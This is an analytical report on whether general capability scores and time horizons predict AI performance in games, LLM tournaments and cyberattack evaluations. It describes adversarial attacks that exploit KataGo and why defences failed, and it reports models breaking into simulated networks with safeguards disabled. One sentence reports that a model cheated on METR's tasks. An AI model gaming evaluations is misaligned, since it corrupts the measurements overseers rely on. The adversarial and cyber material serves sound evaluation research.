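Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common among players of middling skill. People enjoy games that reward practice but still let different styles compete. A mediocre player can win with a style that happens to counter the opponent's, but few styles work against the best players. Strategies that lose to almost everything also vary little. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

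The researchers tested this on nine games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by varying how deeply two standard algorithms searched and giving each copy a different random seed. Some of the players were trying to lose. After every pair had played, the researchers found the mixture of strategies that no other strategy could beat on average. They removed the strategies in that mixture and repeated the process with the rest until none were left. If many strategies are removed in the same round, many styles of similar strength counter one another.

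The groups were largest at intermediate skill and got smaller towards the lowest and highest skill levels. Even the strongest players of 3×3 Go needed more than one style. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern across skill levels in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) played on an online platform.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each player uses the opening moves to signal which strategy it is following, and the two then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. Nobody plays like this, so the proof gives little evidence about cycles among players who are trying to win.

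If contests between AI systems have the same shape, a single rating should describe them better as the systems improve, and a general factor would have a better chance of predicting who wins. But the leading models at any time are close in strength, so even small cycles could matter. A cyclic effect of 0.2 in log-odds can change which player is favored when their ratings differ by 0.1, though it hardly affects a match when they differ by 2.

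The finding also comes from games people chose to play because they reward skill. Czarnecki and colleagues found no spinning top in Blotto, a game from economic theory in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so good players have to be unpredictable. The number of strategies they need to mix keeps growing with skill. Choosing which of many computers to guard probably resembles Blotto more than chess.

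### Average strength and the worst opponent

Ratings describe how a player does against a range of opponents. Exploitability is how much a player loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with what perfect play would achieve. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player breaks even against opponents who choose at random. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses half the games and wins a quarter, for an average loss of 0.25 per game. Ratings from games against random opponents would not reveal this weakness.

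Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best reply to a Go program. Researchers instead train an attacker against it. The attacker's results give a minimum for how exploitable the program is, but a failed attack does not prove that the program is safe.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained by playing many games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions, and used its network to predict its replies. The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early by passing, and a simple rule against passing too soon stopped this attack completely.

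The researchers then trained another attacker against the program with this rule in place. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that looked at about 4,000 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is already much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo looked at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

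The attacker loses to amateurs, even though by the Elo formula its 97% win rate against KataGo should put it more than 600 points above KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, so amateurs, the attacker and KataGo form a three-player cycle in one of the most carefully studied games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

People can copy the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same attack against several other leading Go programs.

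Wang and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the spinning-top idea, which implies that cycles should be rare among players as strong as KataGo. The results do contradict the simplest form of the idea, in which every player at a higher level beats every player at a lower one. But the version that Czarnecki and colleagues measured only requires a stronger group to do at least as well as a weaker group when each uses its best mixture of strategies, so one odd program that beats KataGo does not contradict it. In most of the games that Czarnecki and colleagues studied, including 3×3 Go, the players were standard search algorithms that nobody had trained to find a particular opponent's weakness, which is probably why nothing like the ring attack appeared.

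### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns improving for nine rounds. The other replaced the neural network with a transformer, the design behind modern language models, in case the old type of network caused the vulnerability. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence, and the table shows how often they won.

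| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
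| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring, adapted from the original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked against the attacks it was built for. Blocking a known attack took few resources, but the protection rarely extended to new variants, even those that people could hardly tell apart from the original. The separately trained attacker beat the nine-round defence with less than 5% of the compute used to train that defence. Still, the defences increased the resources that attacks required, and deeper search made most attacks less effective. Tseng and colleagues suggest that two other approaches might eventually work: training against a much larger collection of attacks, and using a program that updates itself while an opponent is probing it.

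KataGo switched to transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient. The switch alone probably has not removed the vulnerability, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable too. The new ratings cannot show whether the vulnerability remains, because they come from games between KataGo's own versions.

### What Go can tell us about general models

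KataGo only plays Go and has no ECI score or time horizon, so the attacks on it cannot show how exploitability varies with general capability. They do show that a system can be very strong on average and still have a weakness that an amateur could learn to avoid.

KataGo's training may make this weakness unusually likely. It practised almost entirely against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this kept it from exploring strange positions. General models learn from text written by millions of people, including warnings about tricks and scams. They can also use new information immediately. A person can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few sentences, and a language model could read the same explanation, though it might still fail to apply it during a game. KataGo cannot read, so its developers had to retrain it.

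The attackers also had the unusual advantage of unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same advantage. The developer of a commercial model can watch for suspicious accounts and update the model. But attacks can carry over from one system to another, as the ring attack did, so an attacker could develop an attack on an open model and use it against a commercial one.

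Tseng and colleagues are more pessimistic. Go allows only a few hundred moves at a time, its programs are far better than people, and they train against an opponent from the start. If developers cannot make a program robust under these conditions, they will probably find it harder to do so for open-ended work. This is a good reason to expect general models to have exploitable weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether more capable models have fewer of them. Extra search helped KataGo a little, lowering the original attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%.

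### Which results could a general factor predict?

A general factor is most likely to predict a model's average results against a fixed population of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every pair plays equally often, fitted ratings reproduce each player's average win rate exactly, even when the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. In the first example, A, B and C each win 50% of their games overall, as their equal ratings imply.

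Averaging also removes much of the effect of style. Suppose a model's general capability gives it log-odds of 0.5 against every opponent in a group, while its style adds 1 against half of them and subtracts 1 against the rest. It wins 82% of games against the first half and 38% against the second. Its average is 60%, close to the 62% that capability alone would predict. Tournaments between language models and trials against people could test whether the general factor predicts such averages. But the mix of opponents has to stay the same, since a model that does well against today's negotiators may do badly once more of them use the style that counters it.

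A single factor could easily miss how a model does against its worst opponent. A monitoring system might catch 99% of the attacks in a varied test and still miss every attack of one rare kind. The 99% is a fair estimate of its performance against attackers who choose their methods at random, but it is almost irrelevant if attackers can practise against a copy of the system, because they will look for the kind it misses.

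A rating that predicted the first game of a contest may also be wrong by the second if the opponent learns during the contest. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, starting each with two free stones as a handicap. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly and then changed plan. Shin opened the second with a long standard sequence that filled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to make up the roughly 17 points the free stones were worth, and won by 4.5 points. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin also won the third, by 11.5 points, after securing territory and avoiding fights. KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier games against professionals with the same handicap, and few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win the match.

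The conditions favoured Shin, who had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Three games are also too few to separate learning from luck, since a player with a constant 30% chance in each game would win such a match 22% of the time. But only Shin could learn from the earlier games. KataGo opened the third game differently from the first two, but not because of anything it had learned about Shin. Ratings from isolated games would not measure this ability to learn from earlier games. General models can keep notes and revise their plans, so a factor that predicted how quickly they learn might also predict some of their results against opponents who adapt.

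## Do general capability and time horizon predict which model wins strategic games?

Unlike KataGo, general language models have benchmark scores that can be compared with their game results. In 2026, researchers ran two large sets of tournaments of strategic games between language models. One set used newly invented games, and the other used mostly familiar ones such as chess and poker. Newer and more capable models usually won in both. But capability scores and time horizons poorly predicted which of two leading models was better, and the rankings changed a lot from game to game.

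### Betting games that no model had seen before

A model may be good at chess or poker partly because its training text contains many chess games and a lot of poker advice. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a program that invents two-player betting games with hidden cards. In one of them, the deck has eight cards and each player gets three cards and ten chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds points and each king subtracts some. No model could have memorised how to play such a game, though it could still use its general knowledge of betting.

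The program proposed 12,351 games, and 2,000 passed checks for fairness and playability. The researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible and had 12 models play 40,412 matches, each a single deal. Models played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither side benefited from better cards. The researchers rated the models with a formula like Bradley-Terry's that uses chip margins instead of wins. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average. Llama 3.3, a much older open model, came last, at 2.56 chips per game below the average.

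To test whether these ratings applied beyond the 50 games, the researchers drew ten more games from the same program and predicted each model's strength before any match. Over 440 matches, the predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.99). On ten generated card games with no betting, the correlation was still 0.83.

They also built six quite different games: three card games, a board game with hidden pieces, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. Results in each game correlated with the original ratings at 0.66 to 0.88, and the combined results correlated at 0.95. The table shows the ten models that played the six games. The middle column gives each model's average result across the games, in units of how much a player's winnings vary under random play. The last column gives the model's score on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot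 Arena.

| Model | 50 betting games (chips per game) | Six other games | LMArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 1.17 | 1474 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1487 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1502 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.42 | 1452 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.16 | 1417 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.50 | 1433 |
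| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.53 | 1441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −1.50 | 1318 |

A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach when the models vary this much in strength. Among the five strongest models alone, the correlation is 0.70. Astra ranks first and Fable 5.1 fifth in both sets of games, and the three models between them are nearly tied.

A single rating also misses some of the variation in how well a model plays from one game to another. Shadarevian and colleagues compared this variation with the variation in average strength between models. After they corrected for noise, the game-to-game variation was about a third as large (a ratio of 0.34, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.54), so average strength accounted for 1/1.34, or about 75%, of the remaining variation. Without Llama, the ratio rises to 0.65 and the share drops to 61%, though the interval for that ratio is wide (0.14 to 1.31).

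Stronger models lead by more in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. The gap between the best and worst model is 1.8 chips per game in the one-third of games where this matters least and 5.0 chips in the one-third where it matters most.

For 27 of the smaller games, the researchers could calculate an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. The leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Equilibrium play often requires choosing at random between moves, but the strongest models almost always give the same answer to the same prompt. By exploiting this predictability, an ideal opponent could gain about 0.13 chips per deal against the weakest models, 0.06 against the top group and 0.02 against Astra. So in these games, more capable models seem to be harder to exploit as well as stronger on average.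 But the calculation covers only failures to randomise, in games small enough to solve, so it could not have found a different kind of weakness such as KataGo's blindness to rings.

### Is this skill separate from general capability?

The agreement between the two sets of games could simply mean that some models are better at everything. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with a partial correlation, the association between two measures that remains after a third is held fixed. If $A$ is strength in the 50 betting games, $B$ is strength in the six other games and $C$ is the LMArena score, the formula is

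$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Across the ten models, the two sets of games correlate at 0.95, and LMArena correlates at 0.72 with each of them. (Across all eleven models in the study with an LMArena score, it correlates at 0.75 with the betting games.) Controlling for LMArena, the partial correlation between the two sets is (0.95 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.00. The researchers had planned this test using only the three games that were complete at the time, and that version gave 0.98. They added the six-game version afterwards.

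Models that do better in the betting games than their LMArena scores suggest, such as Astra and GPT-5.4, also do better than expected in the other games. Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 do worse than expected in both. If LMArena measured general capability well, a separate strategic skill would be the natural explanation.

But LMArena measures what users like, which includes tone, clarity and formatting as well as ability, so controlling for it leaves much of general capability in the results. Suppose there is no separate strategic skill, and general capability correlates at 0.975 with results in each set of games and at 0.74 with LMArena. The two sets of games then correlate at 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.95, and LMArena correlates with each at 0.975 × 0.74 = 0.72. These are the observed correlations, so the partial correlation is again 0.90, even though general capability is the only thing linking the two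 sets of games. The partial correlation would fall to zero only if the control correlated with each set of games at about 0.975.

LMArena scores may also be inaccurate for the best models. Among the five strongest in the table, LMArena ranks Fable 5.1 first and Astra last, but the Epoch Capabilities Index puts Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, as Lee reported. Astra also did better than Fable 5.1 in the games, so it may have outperformed its LMArena score simply because its general capability is greater than that score suggests.

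The evidence therefore shows that the games measure something user preferences miss, and that this carries over between quite different games. We can't yet tell whether it is specific to strategy. Repeating the analysis with the ECI as the control would test this much better, although the interval would still be wide with ten models.

### Reasoning about the opponent did not pay off

The most obvious reason contests might differ from benchmarks is that they reward skill at reading an opponent, but the betting games gave models little chance to use that skill. Each match was a single deal. A model had no memory of earlier deals and did not know which model it was playing, so it could learn only from the few moves it saw.

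Shadarevian and colleagues had another language model read 9,778 samples of the players' reasoning and score how much each player used its own hidden cards as evidence, planned ahead and thought about its opponent. Reasoning about hidden cards was associated with winning more chips in games where those cards mattered more, as was planning ahead in games that reward planning. Reasoning about the opponent had no such association, even in games where the best move depends heavily on who the opponent is. The leading models' advantage was also smaller in those games. These are only correlations, and players may think harder about an opponent when they are already in trouble.

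A separate experiment used opponents that followed fixed strategies written by other models. When the researchers told a model its opponent's exact strategy, it won about 0.72 more chips per game than when they hid it. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible reply and 1 is the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it didn't know the strategy and 1.02 when it did, which is perfect play within the margin of error. Leading models can therefore exploit a strategy that someone describes to them. The researchers did not test whether models could work out a strategy by playing the same opponent repeatedly, as Shin did against KataGo.

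In one three-card game, a model could reason well and still lose because it misjudged its opponent. Astra worked out that a perfect player holding the jack should often bluff against the queen. But Llama called with the queen every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff, and its rating in this game was −0.95. GPT-5.4 worked out the same equilibrium but always folded the queen, which happened to be right because almost nobody else bluffed. The results for a single game are too noisy to show that Astra is bad at it. Still, the players differed here in their guesses about how others behave, which a capability benchmark would probably not measure.

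### Chess, poker and eight other games

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, gives models more chance to adapt. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) described the platform's rules and tested ten models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game about lying and spotting liars. Poker matches last 100 hands, and a model sees the full record of earlier hands, including the cards its opponent held. Under the system prompt, the model should play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate when it can exploit the opponent's habits.

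*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI across ten games and 147,015 episodes. An episode is one complete game or, in poker, one 100-hand match. The games include chess, poker, checkers, bargaining, a hidden-board connection game and two team games. The researchers fitted one Elo-style rating per model to all ten games together, weighting each game equally.

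Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). Newer models generally do better, and the best model from each developer is a recent one, but there are clear exceptions. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a higher rating (164.5) than Claude Opus 4.6 (146.9), released ten months later, and its successor Opus 4.7 (122.4). The 95% intervals for o3 and the two Claude models do not overlap, so chance in the matches is an unlikely explanation.

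The overall rating assumes that each model has a single transitive strength across all games, which Plomecka and colleagues list among the study's limitations. A model's strength can vary greatly between games. The expected win rate for o3 against Opus 4.6 is 53% based on their overall ratings, more than 99% based on their chess ratings (931 and 50), and 47% based on their poker ratings (333 and 352). Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall and in both chess and checkers, but last of the 39 models in another game.

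Two models with nearly the same overall rating can also have very different strengths. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of each other in an early version of the rankings. But Opus 5 won their matches in every board game with no hidden information except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and at poker, by 118 episodes to 82.

Among the 28 models that played poker, the rank correlation between per-game ratings is 0.57 for chess and checkers, 0.40 for checkers and poker, and 0.34 for chess and poker. Epoch's benchmarks correlate at about 0.68 even when they test different subjects. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of these 28 models came out within about a year of each other, and a narrow range of ability weakens correlations. Even so, a general factor seems to explain less of the variation in game ratings than in benchmark scores.

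The two projects' ratings do not agree very well either. Among the six leading models that took part in both, the rank correlation is only about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on how near-ties are treated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top group at the invented betting games but finished 27th of 28 at Game Arena's poker. Real poker has larger stakes relative to each bet, many more possible situations and a long record of the opponent's play, and any of these differences could explain the result. Skill at one kind of betting game may therefore not imply skill at another.

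Lee's ECI scores allow a small check of whether general capability predicts game results. Astra has 166 points, Fable 5.1 has 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. Their overall Game Arena ratings follow the same order, at 313, 232 and 222. But Sol is rated above Fable 5.1 in both chess and poker, despite its lower ECI score. The chess gap is 371 points, which implies that Sol would win about 89% of their games.

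### How well models play chess now

Older chess results are a bad guide to current models. In December 2025, the highest rating that the LLM Chess benchmark reported for a language model was 758 Elo, roughly a novice's strength. Game Arena uses a different scale, with its weakest model set at zero, so Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1,648 does not mean that it plays like a human club player with that rating. Differences between models' ratings still show how much they have improved. Carbon is rated 717 points above o3, so it should win about 98% of their games.

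Improvement has sometimes been sudden. Claude models used to be very weak at chess, and the three Claude 4.5 models came last among those that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked in their February 2026 line-up. By November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 763 points and Fable 5.2 had reached 1,315. Successive versions of one developer's models can therefore differ by more than 500 points at a single game, so general trends are unreliable for forecasting performance at any particular game.

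The chess ratings partly measure how well a model keeps track of the board. At each turn, the model gets the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it is told only that the move was invalid, and it loses the game after four failed attempts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used a chess engine to track which model was ahead in each game. The models were roughly level in the opening, where memorised moves help most, and separated quickly in the middle of the game.

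### Comparing time horizons with game ratings

Only a few models have both a METR time horizon and a Game Arena rating. The next table pairs the two measures. The horizons for the four models in the middle of the table come from METR's data file, as copied in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon for o3 comes from the list Donahue used. Astra's horizon, rounded to a working week, was reported by Faisal from METR's newer set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

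| Model | Time horizon (hours) | Overall rating | Chess | Checkers | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 165 | 931 | 987 | 333 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 208 | 893 | 1,088 | 312 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 177 | 831 | 965 | 363 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 228 | 1,315 | 974 | 187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 147 | 50 | 885 | 352 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 | 313 | 1,437 | 1,328 | 439 |

To get a rank correlation, one ranks the models on both measures and takes the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks. With $n$ models, the correlation is

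$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For the overall ratings, the differences are 1, 2, 0, 1, 4 and 0. Their squares add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/210, or 0.37. Doing the same for each game, and then leaving out one model at a time, gives these results:

| Models included | Overall | Chess | Checkers | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| Without GPT-6 Astra | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
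| Without Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Six models are far too few for a firm conclusion. If horizons and ratings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.37 or more would appear about a quarter of the time, and the correlation would have to be at least 0.89 to pass a conventional significance test. The result also depends heavily on single models. Astra has the longest horizon and the highest rating in every column, and without it there is almost no sign of a positive relationship. The relationship looks very strong if Opus 4.6, which has the second-longest horizon but the lowest overall rating, is excluded instead.

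Adding a model can change the correlation just as much. METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, when the longest horizon on record was under three hours, so the model must rank last or second to last on horizon. It also has the lowest overall rating of the seven. Including it raises the overall correlation to between 0.54 and 0.61, still below the 0.79 needed to pass a conventional significance test with seven models.

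Several other models are not in the table because they lack a reliable time horizon. METR lists no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is unreliable because the model cheated on METR's tasks. Its horizon would be about 11 hours if every cheating run counted as a failure and more than 270 hours if every one counted as a success, according to Metavert.

The narrow range of horizons is another problem. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are all between 5.7 and 6.4 hours, and the 95% interval for each covers at least a threefold range, so the order of these three is close to arbitrary. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to more than 60. If its true horizon were 5.5 hours instead of 12, it would rank just above o3, and the correlation for the six models would rise from 0.37 to 0.89. The 12-hour estimate may be too high, since METR (2026) found that it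 falls by 40% when the publicly available tasks are left out. Even with that reduction, Opus 4.6 would be slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For the same six models, release order predicts overall rating better than time horizon does, with a correlation of about 0.77. Six models are too few to prove that release dates are more informative. But time horizon is only useful for predicting these games if it adds something to knowing which model is newer, and there is no sign of that in these data.

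### Differences in prompting and reasoning

The two measures also come from very different test conditions. METR gives a model tools for working on a computer and adjusts the setup on practice tasks before measuring a horizon. To keep conditions equal, Game Arena's designers gave every model the same text prompts and, in the original tournaments, no tools. A model with a long time horizon could probably write a decent chess program and let it choose the moves, but in those tournaments it had to reason out each move itself. Game ratings under these rules may therefore understate how well a capable agent would do in a real contest that allowed software.

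How long a model reasons matters too. Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings for four models. All four won more at the high setting, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant, and it came from just three games. But that gain is slightly larger than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main tournament, so changing the reasoning setting may sometimes matter as much as moving to a newer model.

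Plomecka and colleagues report that in the board games where Opus 5 came out ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, it used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per turn. In the games Sol won, Sol used just over twice as many as Opus 5. Their different strengths may partly reflect how much each model reasoned in each game.

But reasoning length can't explain all the differences in rating. In chess, o3 used about 19,600 tokens per turn and Opus 4.6 about 6,100, which might account for some of their 881-point gap. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was rated slightly above o3 while using only about 1,500, and Grok 4.7 was rated below o3 despite using 30,000. A fairer comparison with time horizons would give each model the same tools and a similar budget in both tests. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

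### How much a longer horizon improves the odds

A forecaster may care more about how quickly results improve against a fixed opponent than about how current models rank. The ratings give a rough estimate of this for OpenAI's models, with o3 as the opponent. Astra's time horizon is about 20 times as long as o3's, and its ratings imply that it would beat o3 in 95% of chess games, 88% of checkers games and 65% of 100-hand poker matches. Over all ten games together, the figure is 70%.

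The same increase in time horizon therefore corresponds to very different odds of winning in different games. Luck is one reason, since even a much better player can lose a short poker match, and longer matches would favour Astra more. Any formula for converting hours of task length into a chance of winning would have to account for the kind of contest.

The relationship looks more regular when results are averaged over games. The twentyfold increase in time horizon from o3 to Astra is 4.3 doublings, and Astra's overall rating is 149 points higher, or about 34 points per doubling. At that rate, GPT-5.4 should be 52 points above o3 and is 44 above. Gemini 3.1 Pro should be 58 above and is 63 above, while GPT-5.2 should be 54 above and is only 12 above. These errors are small enough that the rule might be useful for rough forecasts of average results.

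Opus 4.6 is a clear exception to the rule. Its time horizon predicts a rating 89 points above o3's, but its actual rating is 18 points below o3's. Even if its true horizon were at the bottom of METR's interval, the predicted rating would be about 48 points above o3's, so uncertainty in the horizon can explain some of the error but not most of it. The more likely cause is that Anthropic's models of that period were unusually good at software work but unusually bad at several of these games, which fits the pattern Burnham called "Claudiness".

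## Do they predict performance against people who resist?

Every opponent in those tournaments was another language model. Human opponents can compare notes, look for tricks that work only on AI, and come back the next day with a better plan. A trial must include several models to show whether more capable ones handle such opponents better, and few trials do. Cybersecurity has the most data, but most of its tests leave out the people who would defend a real network.

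### Time horizons for cyberattacks

Several groups have used METR's method to measure time horizons in offensive cybersecurity, where the model is the attacker. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) tested models on five existing benchmarks and estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus Research later did a similar study with ten professional security experts. It found horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

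The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has its own tasks in which models find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses horizons at 80% reliability and compares their growth with METR's results for software.

| Source | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cybersecurity | About five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
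| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| METR, as analysed by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

Horizons for cyberattacks have therefore grown at nearly the same rate as those for software, as one would expect if both depended on a shared factor. The lengths of the horizons agree much less well. Lyptus found a horizon of three hours for Opus 4.6, a quarter of the 12 hours METR measured on software tasks. And if the horizon in Peters's study had doubled every five months, it would have reached only about 16 minutes by the time Opus 4.6 came out. The studies used different tasks, human completion times and limits on how much a model could write, so their horizons can't be compared directly.

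AISI's tasks soon became too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend implied. Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tests complete attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. In the two ranges it used in early 2026, the model started with access to a small company network and had to work its way through it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, the 32-step The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos was also the first model to complete the other range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

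AISI planted weaknesses in these ranges for models to find. It acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

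*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more successful and much faster and cheaper, succeeding in all 12 of its runs with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

This jump was hard to predict from general capability scores, because GPT-6 Astra's ECI is only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On Epoch's curve, rising from 10% to 90% success within four points requires a slope of about 1.1, five times as steep as the slope for ARC-AGI. OpenAI may have improved cyber skills faster than other skills, or Zero Energy may have one or two very hard steps that Sol always failed and Astra always completed. All the runs were on the same network, so 11 successes are much weaker evidence than successes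 on 11 different networks would be.

Zero Energy is much closer to a well-run company's network than the earlier ranges were, but its security controls were set up beforehand, so they are still fixed obstacles rather than opponents.

### What a test without defenders leaves out

Suppose an attack takes 20 actions, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that gets the attacker thrown out. A model that makes no technical mistakes would always succeed if nobody were watching. With a defender, its chance of finishing is

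$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Halving the risk of an alert would raise this to 60%, and so would finding a route that takes 10 actions instead of 20. General capability could therefore help against a defender even if models got no better at hiding, because a better planner may need fewer actions. But a longer time horizon could also lead a model to attempt longer attacks, and an attack with 60 actions would succeed only 5% of the time.

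The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test some of these skills separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of challenges. FrontierCyber uses real software and devices with no planted weaknesses, and CyScenarioBench tests complete attacks with many stages. The third set consists of short, well-defined tasks in three categories, including evasion (avoiding detection).

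| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion is the closest of these skills to outwitting an opponent, and it barely changed while nearly everything else improved a lot. If this is typical, models can get better at breaking in much faster than they get better at staying hidden. But the three categories together have only 22 short tasks, so the evasion score may depend on a handful. If both models always solved the same half of the evasion tasks and never solved the others, both would score about 50%, and an improvement too small to solve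 another task would not show up.

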